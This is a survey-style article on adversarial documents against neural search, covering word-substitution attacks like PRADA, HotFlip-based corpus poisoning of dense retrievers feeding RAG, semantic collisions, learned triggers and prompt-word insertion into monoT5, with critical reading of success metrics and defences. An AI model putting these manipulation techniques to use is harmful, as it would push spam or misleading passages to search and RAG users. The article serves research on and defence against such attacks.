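# Adversarially optimized documents in neural search: attacks on rerankers, dense retrievers and retrieval-augmented generation, and the defences

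## How neural search ranks documents and what an attacker controls

A search engine gives each document a score that estimates how well it answers a query, then ranks the documents by score. Older engines computed the score mainly from the words that the query and document share and, on the web, from the links between pages. Neural search adds models trained on examples of which documents people judge relevant. An adversarial document is written or altered so that such a model ranks it higher than its content warrants. The attacker does not need to break into any system, because search engines collect documents from the public and the author of a page controls its text.

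People have long manipulated search rankings. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which attacks neural rankers by swapping words, divides the older methods into term spamming, which tailors a page's text to chosen queries, and link spamming, which builds links to make a page look important. The crudest kind of term spamming is keyword stuffing, and *Robust Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hotel page that keeps repeating "best resort". According to *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a November 2025 survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, such tricks can still affect neural models considerably, but spam filters catch them easily. Much of the newer research looks for changes that raise a document's score and escape notice.

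### One query through the pipeline

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) searches 21 million Wikipedia passages to answer questions such as "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage that answers this question describes the actor Sala Baker, best known for playing "the villain Sauron". Running a large neural network over all 21 million passages for every question would take far too long, so search systems usually work in two stages. A fast first stage picks perhaps 100 candidates, and a slower model, the reranker, puts them in order. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a common technique in real systems. An attacker's document has to succeed at both stages, because a document that misses the first never reaches the reranker, however well it would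 have scored there.

Researchers often test both stages, and attacks on them, with *MS MARCO* (2016), a dataset of about one million questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing and 8.8 million passages from web pages. The Deep Learning track of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, adds small sets of queries with much fuller relevance judgments on a four-point scale. These sets had 43 queries per task in 2019. In 2020 they had 54 for passages and 45 for documents, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021).

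The first stage is often lexical, meaning that it scores a document by the query words it contains. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a weight for each shared word and corrects for the document's length. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) uses BM25 as the first stage of its pipeline, so every candidate must contain at least one word of the query. The Sauron passage contains "Lord of the Rings", but it gets no score for "bad guy", and many other passages about the films match the question just as well.

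A dense retriever gets around this by comparing vectors instead of words. Karpukhin and colleagues used two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. One turns the question into a list of 768 numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for each passage. The score is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training pulls the vectors of a question and its correct passage together and pushes wrong passages away, so that texts about a "bad guy" and a "villain" can end up close to each other. On a set of real Google questions, the retriever's first 20 passages contained an answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. But BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset whose annotators wrote their questions with the passage in front of them and so reused its words.

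The passage vectors do not depend on the query, so the system can compute them once and store them. This makes search fast, since at query time the system only has to encode the query and find the nearest passage vectors. Because each passage has the same vector for every query, an attacker can try to place one passage near many queries.

Rerankers give up this shortcut. A cross-encoder takes the query and one candidate together as a single text, so every word of one can affect how the model processes every word of the other. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes an early version, in which BERT takes a combined input of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the probability that the passage is relevant. On MS MARCO, reordering BM25's first 1,000 passages this way raised the mean reciprocal rank from 16.7 to 36.5. This measure is the average of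 one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, here within the top ten and multiplied by 100. Because the model scores each passage separately, an attacker can move one document above its rivals by raising its score, without changing theirs.

Large language models can do the same job without any training for it. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) describes three ways to get a ranking out of one:

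- Measure how probable the model finds the query after it has processed the passage.
- Ask whether the passage is relevant, and use the probability of the answer as a score.
- Show the model a group of numbered passages and ask it to list the numbers in order of relevance. This produces no scores at all.

The paper favoured the third option, and GPT-4 with that prompt beat the best specially trained rerankers of the time on most of the paper's tests. Because 100 passages were too many for ChatGPT's input, the system ordered them 20 at a time, starting from the bottom of BM25's list and moving up ten places after each step. A passage that begins at position 95 must finish in the upper half of eight successive groups before it is compared with the passages at the top. Unlike with a cross-encoder, a passage's place depends on which other passages share its group.

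A web search engine shows the final list to a person. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system instead copies the first few passages into the input of a language model, which writes an answer from them. Question-answering systems had a similar design before the term became common. Nogueira and Cho, for example, describe a pipeline that sends the top ten or fifty documents to a module that produces the answer. The user of such a system may never look at the passages, so an adversarial passage only has to be among the few that the model receives.

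Operators have good reason to accept the risks of these models. In the 2019 TREC evaluation, Craswell and colleagues found that the best system with a pretrained language model outscored the best traditional one by 29.4% on documents and 37.4% on passages. The score they used rewards placing relevant results near the top.

### Gradients, and why text is harder to perturb than an image

Many attacks start from a gradient. A neural network computes a relevance score from a long list of input numbers. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, that measure how fast the score would change if that number increased slightly. Developers train the model using slopes with respect to its weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes slopes with respect to the document.

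The rest is fairly simple with an image, because pixels are brightness values and the attacker can shift each one slightly in the direction that raises the score. Thousands of shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Wu and colleagues cite the best-known case, from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which such noise led a classifier to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

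Text can't be changed in steps that small. A language model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient gives a direction in which to move it, but the resulting vector usually doesn't match any real token. One early method moved the vectors and then took the nearest real words, and the results were often nonsense. HotFlip, a method from 2018, instead uses the gradient to choose among real tokens. For one position in the text, it takes the dot product of the gradient with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest value should raise the score most. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) adapted HotFlip to dense retrieval in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, and noted that this step takes little compute because a single matrix multiplication covers the whole vocabulary. The result is only an estimate, because the gradient is reliable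 only near the old token's vector and the new token's vector may be far away. The attacker still has to check how the swap changes the real score.

Even the smallest edit to a text replaces a whole token, which a reader can see and which may change the meaning. Attacks on text therefore need a rule for which changes are acceptable, whereas attacks on images can cap how much each pixel changes.

### What the attacker can change and see

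Published attacks differ so much in their assumptions that a success figure is hard to interpret without knowing them. Nearly all assume that the attacker controls documents but not the model or the user's query. (Liu and colleagues mention a few backdoor attacks, which insert documents into the training data, but describe the work on these as limited.) Four further questions distinguish the threat models.

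In the setting of Wu and colleagues, the attacker owns a page, the target document, and edits it. The edited version must rank higher than the original and stay close to it in meaning. Zhong and colleagues instead let the attacker add new passages to the collection, which is called corpus poisoning. They consider this realistic for open platforms such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A new passage need not resemble any earlier text, so the attacker has much more freedom, and the natural limit becomes the number of passages. Zhong and colleagues added at most 500, less than 0.02% of the collection. Liu and colleagues report that studies generally stay within 10% of the collection, a loose limit that would allow about 880,000 passages on MS MARCO.

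An attack on the first stage tries to get a document onto the candidate list, while an attack on the reranker usually starts with a document already on it. Success against the reranker in that case does not show that the altered document would still get past the first stage.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and observe the results. Wu and colleagues divide black-box attacks into two cases. In the easier one, the attacker sees each document's relevance score, so even an edit that doesn't change the ranking gives feedback. In the harder one, which they consider closer to real search engines, the attacker sees only the rank positions of the top results.

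White-box attacks can be a practical threat. Karpukhin and colleagues published the trained weights of their retriever, and an operator who uses a public model unchanged in effect gives every attacker white-box access. An attacker who sees only rank positions can still build a surrogate, a model that imitates a hidden ranker. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports training a small cross-encoder only on ChatGPT's orderings of 20 passages for each of 10,000 queries, and the resulting model outperformed a much larger reranker on a standard set of benchmarks. The purpose was cheaper search, but an attacker can use much the same method.

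**Which queries does the attacker target?** The simplest attack promotes one document for one query, which is of limited use to a spammer because people word the same need in many ways. Liu and colleagues' survey cites a figure from Google that 15% of its daily searches are new. A topic-wide attack tries to raise the document for a group of related queries, such as "How to treat diabetes?" and "Diabetes drugs", an example from Liu and colleagues' 2024 tutorial. The most ambitious attacks target any query users may ask, including ones the attacker has never seen.

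Attacks differ in whether the text must look natural. Wu and colleagues require edits that are fluent and that a human judge would not notice. Zhong and colleagues set no such requirement, and their passages are visibly unnatural, which, as they acknowledge, makes simple defences possible. How much this matters depends on who reads the result. A garbled page at the top of a web search will put people off, but in a RAG system the text may go only to the language model.

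### How researchers measure an attack

The most common measure is the success rate. Wu and colleagues define it as the share of attacked documents that rank higher after the attack than before, averaged first over the documents attacked for each query and then over the queries. A document that climbs from position 60 to 59 counts the same as one that climbs from 60 to 1, although only the second is likely to gain any readers.

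This can rank a weaker attack above a stronger one. Suppose two attacks are each tried on ten documents ranked 60th. Attack A moves all ten up to 59th, while attack B moves nine to first place, each for a different query, and fails on the tenth.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 90% |
| Average rise in positions | 1 | 53.1 |
| Share that reach the top ten | 0% | 90% |

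Many studies therefore report the success rate together with the average rise in rank and the share of documents that reach roughly the top ten. Without these figures, an attack with a success rate above 90% could be serious or trivial.

Corpus poisoning needs a different measure, because a new passage has no earlier position to rise from. Zhong and colleagues measure top-*k* appearance, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the first *k* results. In most of their experiments, *k* is 20. Papers often use the same name for this measure and for success rate, but the two cannot be compared, because top-*k* appearance is a share of queries and success rate is a share of documents. The choice of *k* also matters, because a passage in 18th place counts in full when *k* is 20, but a RAG system that fetches five passages would not retrieve it.

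The remaining measures describe how the attack changed the text. One is the share of words changed. Another is semantic similarity, the cosine of the angle between vectors that a separate model produces from the original and altered texts. Swapping a few words in a long document barely changes this score, even if one swap reverses a claim, so Wu and colleagues also compare the texts sentence by sentence. For naturalness, Liu and colleagues list spam detectors, grammar checkers and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and is high for garbled text. All of these are automatic stand-ins for a human reader, and some studies also ask people to judge the altered documents.

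## Replacing a few words to move past a reranker

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a document, usually with synonyms. The attacker hopes to change the reranker's score without changing how the document reads to people. This can work because a cross-encoder does more than count matching words, and it can give different scores for two words that a person would treat as interchangeable.

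Raval and Verma (2020), in *One word at a time*, started with the opposite aim of pushing relevant documents down. They targeted DRMM, Duet and KNRM, three neural rankers from before BERT. The attacker could look up any document's score for a query but not the gradients, so the attack used differential evolution, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It begins with 500 random candidate edits, each specifying a word to change and how far to move that word's vector. Every round, it combines candidates into new ones and keeps those that lower the document's score the most.

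Changing one word was enough to lower every relevant document by at least one position, for all three models and on both datasets. But this measure is very lenient, since replacing a random word with the word closest to it in meaning also lowered between 50% and 67% of the documents. The difference between the attack and random replacement is clearer for larger drops. On MS MARCO, the attack lowered 87% of relevant passages by five or more positions under Duet and 89% under KNRM, though only 11% under DRMM. Random replacement did so for at most 1%.

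Some of these drops are arguably reasonable, because the passage no longer mentions part of the query. Under DRMM, the attack changed a query word in 65% of the MS MARCO passages. Other drops are harder to justify. For the query "what can be powered by wind", replacing one word of a passage about wind power with "wind" moved it down 12 places, although an extra query word would normally raise a document's score under BM25. When Raval and Verma penalized edits to query words, the attack still lowered every relevant document by at least one place.

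Pushing a relevant document down is probably easier than pushing a poor one up, because most damage to a text makes it look less relevant. But spammers have more use for pushing documents up, which is what Wu and colleagues' PRADA method is designed to do.

### How PRADA chooses its substitutions

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the target is a BERT cross-encoder, and the attacker sees only the order of its results. Without access to gradients, the attacker first trains a surrogate. To get training data, the attacker sends the target a collection of queries and records how it orders 100 candidates for each. The top document is used as a positive example and the other 99 as negatives. This borrows from pseudo-relevance feedback, an old search technique that assumes the top results for a query are relevant. Here it doesn't matter much if that assumption is wrong, because the surrogate only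 has to match the target's rankings.

Imitating the target was easier because the surrogate started from the same pretrained BERT and its training queries came from the same dataset.

The second step finds the words that matter most. For a query q and a target document d, PRADA defines a pairwise hinge loss:

L(q, d) = Σ max(0, β − s(q, d) + s(q, d′))

Here s is the surrogate's score, the sum runs over every other document d′ in the list, and β is a margin, usually 1. Each d′ adds to the loss unless the target document outscores it by at least β. For example, if β is 1, the target document scores 2.0 and the three other documents score 3.5, 2.4 and 0.5, the first two add 2.5 and 1.4. The third adds nothing because the target document is 1.5 ahead of it, so the loss is 3.9.

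The importance of a token h is the squared length of the gradient of this loss with respect to the token's vector e:

I(h) = ‖∂L/∂e‖²

A high value means that a small shift in the vector would change the loss a lot. PRADA keeps the 50 most important tokens in a long document, or 20 in a short passage. The rivals' scores in the formula don't change when the attacker edits the target document, so they affect only the size of the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the document's own score. The attack would therefore rank the tokens in the same order if it used the gradient of that score alone.

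In the third step, the attack moves the vectors of the chosen tokens a few times in the direction that reduces the loss. Methods of this kind usually cap how far a vector may move, but Wu and colleagues removed the cap because it weakened the attack. The attack uses the shifted vectors only as a guide to which kind of replacement should help.

The last step turns the shifted vectors back into text. For each important word, PRADA looks up synonyms in a separate set of word vectors, adjusted so that only synonyms lie close together. It inserts the synonym that best matches the shifted vector and submits the edited document to the real target. If the document's rank improves, PRADA keeps the swap. Otherwise, it restores the old word and moves on to the next word on its list.

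Wu and colleagues give an example with the odd query "government does do", in which a page about the government of Japan rose from 60th place to 35th. The swaps included "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful", which few readers would notice. But "constitutional monarchy" also became "constitution monarchy", and the "it" in a sentence about the constitution became "he".

PRADA has to start its search again for every new pair of query and document. A trigger phrase that works on many documents would take less work. The final step also needs up to 50 rank checks per document. That is easy in an experiment, but the owner of a real page would have to wait for the search engine to fetch the page again after each edit.

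### PRADA compared with keyword repetition

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, one of web documents averaging 1,129 words and one of passages averaging 58. For each query they attacked nine texts ranked between 11th and 100th, one from each band of ten positions. They compared PRADA with several cruder edits of 50 words per document or 20 per passage. One overwrote a stretch of text with repeated query words, and another pasted in sentences from higher-ranked documents.

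| | Documents that rose | Share of document changed | Passages that rose | Share of passage changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| Repeated query words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 99.5% | 24.0% |
| Sentences from higher-ranked texts | 70.9% | 12.9% | 59.9% | 24.3% |
| Random words in place of the first words | 65.9% | 13.0% | 9.3% | 24.5% |

PRADA, the neural attack, has little advantage in success rate over the oldest web spam technique. It did slightly better on long documents but clearly worse on passages, possibly because passages offer fewer words to choose from, as Wu and colleagues suggest. However, PRADA makes smaller edits. It replaces 4.0% of a document's words, which is about 15 words if 50 replaced words make up 13%.

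In the bottom row, overwriting the first 50 words of a document with random ones raised its rank about two times in three. Random words don't improve a document, so some of the rank changes in the document experiment may come from a ranker that reacts erratically to any change near the start. The same edit nearly always failed on passages, so the 91.4% figure there is more convincing evidence that the choice of words matters.

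Repetition is also much easier to detect. Wu and colleagues ran both kinds of altered document through an older spam detector, which scores pages on their use of terms and flags those above a cut-off. At the most lenient cut-off tested, it flagged 81.0% of the pages with repeated query words and 7.1% of PRADA's. At the strictest, it flagged 99.4% and 19.2%. This test is fairly easy for PRADA, since a detector that looks for inflated terms is unlikely to flag synonyms. The comparison also has no figures for unaltered pages, so it doesn't show which cut-offs would avoid flagging too many of them.

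Three people then judged a mix of 360 original documents, 360 altered by PRADA and 360 altered by repetition:

- **Whether the document looked altered.** The judges took 88% of the originals and 85% of PRADA's documents for unaltered, but only 6% of those with repeated query words.
- **Grammar, on a scale from 1 to 5.** The originals averaged 3.50, PRADA's documents 3.23 and the repetitive ones 1.69.
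- **Meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2.** PRADA's documents averaged 1.37. A score of 2 meant that the document agreed completely with the original, and 1 meant that it agreed partly and a reader could still understand the original information.

The last result is the weakest for PRADA. With an average of 1.37, between 32% and 63% of the ratings must have fallen short of full agreement. The automatic measure showed almost none of this problem, putting the average similarity between original and altered sentences at 96.2%. Claims that an attack preserves meaning therefore need to be tested with human judgments. A spammer may not mind a partial loss of meaning as long as the page still sells the product. The loss matters more for the research claim that the model ranks two equivalent texts differently, because a document whose meaning has changed may deserve a different rank.

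Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. When they chose the words to attack at random, 86.1% of documents still rose, and when they shifted the vectors in random directions, 94.7% did. Success fell to 39.6% when they dropped the last step and inserted the word nearest to each shifted vector, with no synonym list and no check of the real rank. Most of the success therefore seems to come from trying synonyms and keeping the ones that work. If so, an operator could weaken the attack by making rank checks slow or expensive, even if the attacker has a good surrogate.

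### How far the documents rise

The success rate counts any rise in rank, and Wu and colleagues report neither the average rise nor the share of documents that reached the top ten. Two later papers report these figures. Their authors used PRADA as a baseline for new attacks, so they had an interest in beating it, but the two papers reach similar conclusions.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, attacked MiniLM, a smaller cross-encoder. They chose passages ranked 51 to 100 for 1,000 queries and let PRADA change at most 20 tokens. With a good surrogate, 77.9% of the passages rose and the average gain was 23 positions, but only 3.5% reached the top ten. PRADA was even less effective on the five passages at the bottom of each list of 1,000, of which 68.0% rose but only 0.1% reached the top 50.

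Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, repeated the test on the same model and range of positions, and found that 59.8% of passages rose and 1.2% reached the top ten. Neither result is an exact replication, because the target model was different and ranked 1,000 candidates per query instead of 100. Still, the results suggest that PRADA mostly moves a document from one obscure position to another.

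These numbers depend somewhat on the quality of the surrogate. When Chen and colleagues trained it on the target's results for 200 queries instead of 6,837, the success rate fell from 77.9% to 69.6%, and the share in the top ten from 3.5% to 1.4%. This fits with the earlier finding that PRADA raises many documents slightly without much guidance. Researchers who developed later imitation attacks put more effort into copying the target.

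PRADA's edits also transfer poorly to some newer rankers. When Bigdeli and colleagues used RankZephyr, an LLM reranker, to rank passages that PRADA had altered for MiniLM, only 25.4% rose, and the average passage fell by 1.6 positions. An attacker therefore can't assume that synonyms chosen for one model will help on another. The result doesn't prove that LLM rerankers resist word substitution, because PRADA had not optimized its swaps for RankZephyr.

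Both papers also cast doubt on how natural the edits look. Using an online grammar checker, Chen and colleagues found 5.5 spelling, grammar and punctuation problems per altered passage, compared with 1.8 in the originals. Their two human judges took 45% of PRADA's passages for normal text, compared with 69% of the originals, whereas Wu and colleagues' judges saw almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues showed people long documents, in which a dozen odd words are easy to miss, while Chen and colleagues used short passages. Chen and colleagues' human test was also small, with 32 texts per method. However, Bigdeli and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 118.4 for PRADA's passages and 45.1 for the originals, so a filter for improbable text would have a difference to detect.

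These experiments also left out the first stage, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge for their own attack. Replacing a query word with a synonym lowers the document's BM25 score, which could push the document off the candidate list. Some later work targets the first stage directly, such as *SentAttack* (2026), a sentence-level attack on dense retrievers.

### Changing a single word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, tested whether a single word swap can raise a document. They used a word they call the query centre, which is the vocabulary word whose vector is closest to the average of the query's word vectors. It is meant to be the word that best sums up the query, and it need not appear in the query.

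They compared three ways to put the word into a document. The first inserts it at the beginning, because earlier work had found BERT rankers especially sensitive to the start of a text. The second substitutes it for the most similar word in the document. These two methods need no access to the model.

The third uses the target's gradients. It computes the same hinge loss and importance score as PRADA, but with the target model instead of a surrogate. It then inserts the query centre at each of the 20 most important positions in turn and keeps the version with the highest score.

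The targets were a BERT reranker and monoT5, a reranker built on another of Google's pretrained models. Each reordered BM25's top 100 passages for the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries. The table shows the share of attacked passages that rose in the ranking.

| | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted at the start | 56.6% | 44.2% | 57.5% | 50.2% |
| In place of the most similar word | 38.1% | 30.9% | 53.8% | 45.5% |
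| Inserted at the best of 20 positions | 91.0% | 87.1% | 65.2% | 59.5% |
| PRADA, with the target's gradients | 96.7% | 97.7% | 69.8% | 59.6% |

The third method comes surprisingly close to PRADA for such a small edit. On BERT with the 2019 queries, it changed 1.5% of the words in a passage and raised passages by 13 positions on average, while PRADA changed 12.3% and raised them by 18. On monoT5, each method raised passages by about 12 positions.

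Karmakar and colleagues gave PRADA direct access to the target's gradients because they lacked the computing resources to train a surrogate. This gave both methods the same access, but we can infer little from the comparison about the setting for which Wu and colleagues designed PRADA, in which the attacker sees only ranks. If the model were hidden, an attacker would have to build an imitation of it before using the third placement, but could still use the other two, which had success rates between 31% and 57%.

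It is also unclear how much the gradients contribute. The third method gets 20 attempts per passage and keeps the best, while the others get one each. Karmakar and colleagues didn't test 20 random positions, and PRADA's results with randomly chosen words suggest that repeated attempts alone can achieve a lot.

Some successes may also not expose a flaw in the ranker. The query centre is chosen to be closely related to the query, and when it is one of the query's own words, inserting it would also raise the passage's BM25 score. In that case the attack is a very mild form of keyword stuffing. The effect's strong dependence on the word's position is better evidence of fragility. On BERT, the same word raised the rank of 57% of passages when placed at the start and 91% when the attacker could choose the best position.

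Passages ranked between about 40th and 80th were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far from the topic for one word to help. On long documents, PRADA also succeeded less often near the top and bottom of the ranking, with rates of 84.5% for positions 11 to 20 and 87.5% for positions 91 to 100, compared with 96.7% overall. A typical gain of 13 positions would move a passage from 60th place to 47th. Someone who looks only at the first page of results wouldn't see the change, but it could matter in a system that passes only the first 50 passages to another model.

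## Short phrases that raise many documents or serve many queries

A trigger is a short string that the attacker adds to a document. Unlike PRADA's substitutions, a trigger can sometimes be reused. The narrowest kind raises the rank of one document for one query. Another kind raises any document for a given query, so a spammer could paste it into hundreds of pages. The broadest kind has to work for every query on a topic, or for a large set of unrelated queries.

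Broad triggers also reveal more about the model. A string that raises documents for unrelated queries can't be relevant to all of them, so the ranker must have learned a shortcut, such as treating certain words as a sign of relevance to any query.

### A sentence that works in any document

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) looked for semantic collisions, which are texts unrelated to a query that a model scores as very similar to it. One of their targets was Birch, a reranker that uses BERT to score each sentence of an article separately and combines these scores with the article's BM25 score. A collision therefore gets the same BERT score in any article, so the attacker needs only one collision per query.

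The attack requires the model's weights. It represents each position in the new sentence as a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, each with a probability. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attack can adjust them using gradients, much as it could adjust the pixels of an image. A second step turns each blend into a real word, from left to right, keeping several of the best partial sentences as it goes. The attack repeats both steps until the score stops improving.

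To keep the collisions unrelated to the query, Song and colleagues banned its main words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to it. The ban also prevented the collisions from raising an article's BM25 score.

The unconstrained search produces incoherent text, which a perplexity filter can catch. Song and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this with a language model. The first adds a penalty for improbable text to the gradient search and fills part of the sentence with very common words. Language models assign repeated common words a high probability, so the filler lowers perplexity but makes the text harder to read. The second shifts the language model's next-word predictions towards words that raise the similarity score, then keeps the continuations that score best on both probability and similarity.

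They inserted the collisions into irrelevant newspaper articles that Birch had ranked between 900th and 1,000th for 50 queries. The last column of the table shows how much genuine text a perplexity filter would also remove if set to catch 90% of the collisions.

| | Reached the top 10 | Reached the top 100 | Genuine text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.6% |
| Unconstrained search | 49.9% | 86.7% | 0.8% |
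| Penalty for improbable text | 20.6% | 69.7% | 29.3% |
| Language model's predictions | 12.3% | 60.6% | 13.7% |

Fluency greatly weakens the attack here, cutting the share of articles in the top ten from about half to an eighth. But it also makes filtering harder, because few search engines could accept discarding 13.7% of their genuine text.

Song and colleagues tested whether collisions transfer between models on two other tasks, detecting paraphrases and choosing replies in a chat. Between 39% and 77% of their collisions also fooled a second model built from the same pretrained model. None of the collisions made for BERT fooled RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained separately. If ranking models behave the same way, an attacker would need to know which pretrained model the search engine uses.

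### From one document to a whole set of queries

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, compared a trigger for a single query and document with one for a set of queries. They attacked two BERT cross-encoders, one trained on MS MARCO passages and one on ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages. The attacker again had access to the model weights.

Wang and colleagues' local attack inserts a few placeholder tokens into a document and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to replace them with tokens that change the score the most. The global attack runs the same search on the average score over all the queries to find a single set of tokens for all of them. The researchers used both attacks to promote documents from the bottom half of a list of 100 and to demote documents from the top half.

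On the passages, three tokens at the start were enough for the local attack to lift texts from the bottom half of the ranking into the top three on average. Three tokens could also push passages from the top half down to between 94th and 100th place. Web pages, which are longer, moved less. On Wang and colleagues' scale, where 100 is the furthest a document could move, one token shifted web pages by 46, five by around 80, seven by more than 90, and twenty by close to the maximum. The global attack was weaker, but its five tokens still lowered highly ranked web pages by 79 positions on average.

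These shifts are much bigger than PRADA's, but Wang and colleagues constrained their attack less. It could use any token in the vocabulary, and the result did not have to be readable. About half the tokens that the local attack chose for promotion were words from the query, so part of the gain comes from ordinary keyword stuffing. The demotion results are better evidence of a flaw in the model, because a page still contains everything that made it relevant after the attacker adds five stray words.

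Tokens at the start of a web page moved it much further in the ranking than tokens in the middle, at the end or at random positions. The start also worked better than the positions with the largest gradients. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT rankers may have learned to give more weight to a document's opening words, but they did not test this explanation.

### One page for every query on a topic

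*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops an attack on a group of related queries. An edited page succeeds at level α if it ranks higher than the original for at least a share α of the queries and its text stays sufficiently similar to the original. With 20 queries and α = 0.75, the edited page must rank higher than the original for at least 15 queries.

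The attacker sees only rank positions, so it first trains a surrogate model. It then chooses changes to the page using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. In one version, each action adds a word to a trigger of up to five words at the start of the page. In the other, each action replaces an important word with a synonym, for up to 50 words.

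After each action, the program compares the page, for each query, with a rival that ranks slightly higher. Unless the page outscores its rival for every query, the program gets a fixed penalty, so it can't earn a reward by raising the page for only some of the queries. Otherwise, the reward is the page's largest lead over a rival, plus a bonus for natural text. As the page climbs, the program chooses rivals further above it, which keeps the target within reach.

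Liu and colleagues built 200 groups of 20 similar queries around MS MARCO. For each group, they attacked ten documents with average ranks between 95 and 100. They compared their attack with PRADA and with PAT, an earlier method that optimizes triggers on an imitation of the ranker. They also tried a crude trigger made of five random words from the group's queries.

| | Rose for at least half the queries | Rose for all 20 | Average rise in positions | Reached the top ten |
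|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned trigger | 100% | 48.6% | 36.7 | 6.5% |
| Random query words | 94.9% | 33.9% | 32.6 | 4.3% |
| PAT | 90.7% | 27.5% | 21.6 | 1.3% |
| Learned synonym swaps | 93.6% | 40.1% | 27.8 | 1.5% |
| PRADA | 86.0% | 15.3% | 16.9 | 0.4% |

Five random query words did almost as well as the learned trigger and better than PAT. In an example from the paper, the learned trigger itself looks like keyword stuffing. It is the phrase "all inclusive resort" plus one more word, and it raised a hotel's page from an average rank of 98.5 to 18.3 for queries about all-inclusive resorts. A person might well consider a page with that phrase more relevant to those queries, so some of this success may not reflect a flaw in the ranker.

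The learned trigger's main advantage over random query words is that it is harder to notice. Three judges thought 82% of the pages with learned triggers were unaltered, compared with 5% of those with random query words and 89% of the originals, though they saw only 50 altered pages per method. A spam detector at its strictest setting flagged 38.3% of the pages with learned triggers and 80.2% of those with random query words.

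Liu and colleagues found that triggers worked best at the start of a document, as Wang and colleagues had. Documents rose by an average of 36.7 positions with the trigger at the start, 25.3 with it in the middle and 23.3 with it at the end.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a defence in which the search engine repeatedly retrains its ranker. It treated any page that had jumped more than 20 places as suspicious and used it as a negative example in retraining. After four rounds, the learned trigger raised pages by only 17.4 positions on average, even though the attacker had kept adapting it. The random query words, which stayed the same throughout, raised them by 7.2. This defence would also penalize legitimate pages that rise quickly, but they did not measure this effect.

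Liu and colleagues trained and tested their attack on the same groups of queries, and left new groups to future work. Wang and colleagues likewise optimized their global tokens on the queries they attacked. It is therefore unclear how well either kind of trigger would work for a query the attacker did not anticipate.

### Words that help or hurt whatever the query

Wang and colleagues' local attack searched separately for each query but kept finding the same words. Across 40 random queries about web pages, "acceptable" repeatedly came up as a word that pushed documents down. When they added the five most frequent of these words to all the top-ranked documents, the documents fell by 83 positions on average, slightly more than under the global attack, which had searched for such words directly.

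The words that recurred in promotion attacks were often about natural disasters, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane". The global attack also chose "earthquakes" and "childbirth". More broadly, words about nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine recurred for both the web pages and the MS MARCO passages.

Wang and colleagues found little support for the obvious explanation, that pages about tornadoes were often marked relevant in the training data. The words were not frequent in the collection and had no strong statistical association with the relevance labels. Both rankers started from the same BERT, so the preference could come from its original training. It could also come from the datasets, since about 24 of the 200 web queries concerned diseases and 14 ethnicity. Repeating the experiment with a different pretrained model would help to separate these explanations.

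In some rerankers, the prompt is a more visible source of shortcuts. The reranker monoT5 receives the query and document inside a fixed prompt that ends with the label "Relevant", and its score is the probability that the next word is "true". *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) tests whether adding words from this prompt to a page raises its score. The attacker needs to know only the prompt and can do without gradients, a surrogate model or a target query.

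They inserted one to five copies of various words at the start, end or random positions, and had monoT5 rerank BM25's top 1,000 passages. The table shows the average change in position for the 2019 TREC queries, using the best arrangement reported for each word and model size.

| Inserted word | Small | Base | Large | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant:" | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
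| "information:" | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| "important" | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |

When Parry and colleagues added "relevant:" to passages, 78% of them rose in the base model's ranking. The average gain was 64 places, but in a list of 1,000, and passages near the top moved less than those in the middle.

The results only partly support the idea that the prompt is the cause. If monoT5 tended to repeat a judgment in the document, "relevant: true" should work better than "relevant: false". Parry and colleagues found this only on the smallest model, and the difference was slight. On the three larger models, "relevant: false" did better. "Information:" was meant as a neutral control, but it produced the largest gain. The effects also change so much with model size that an attacker who guesses the size wrong could lower the document's rank.

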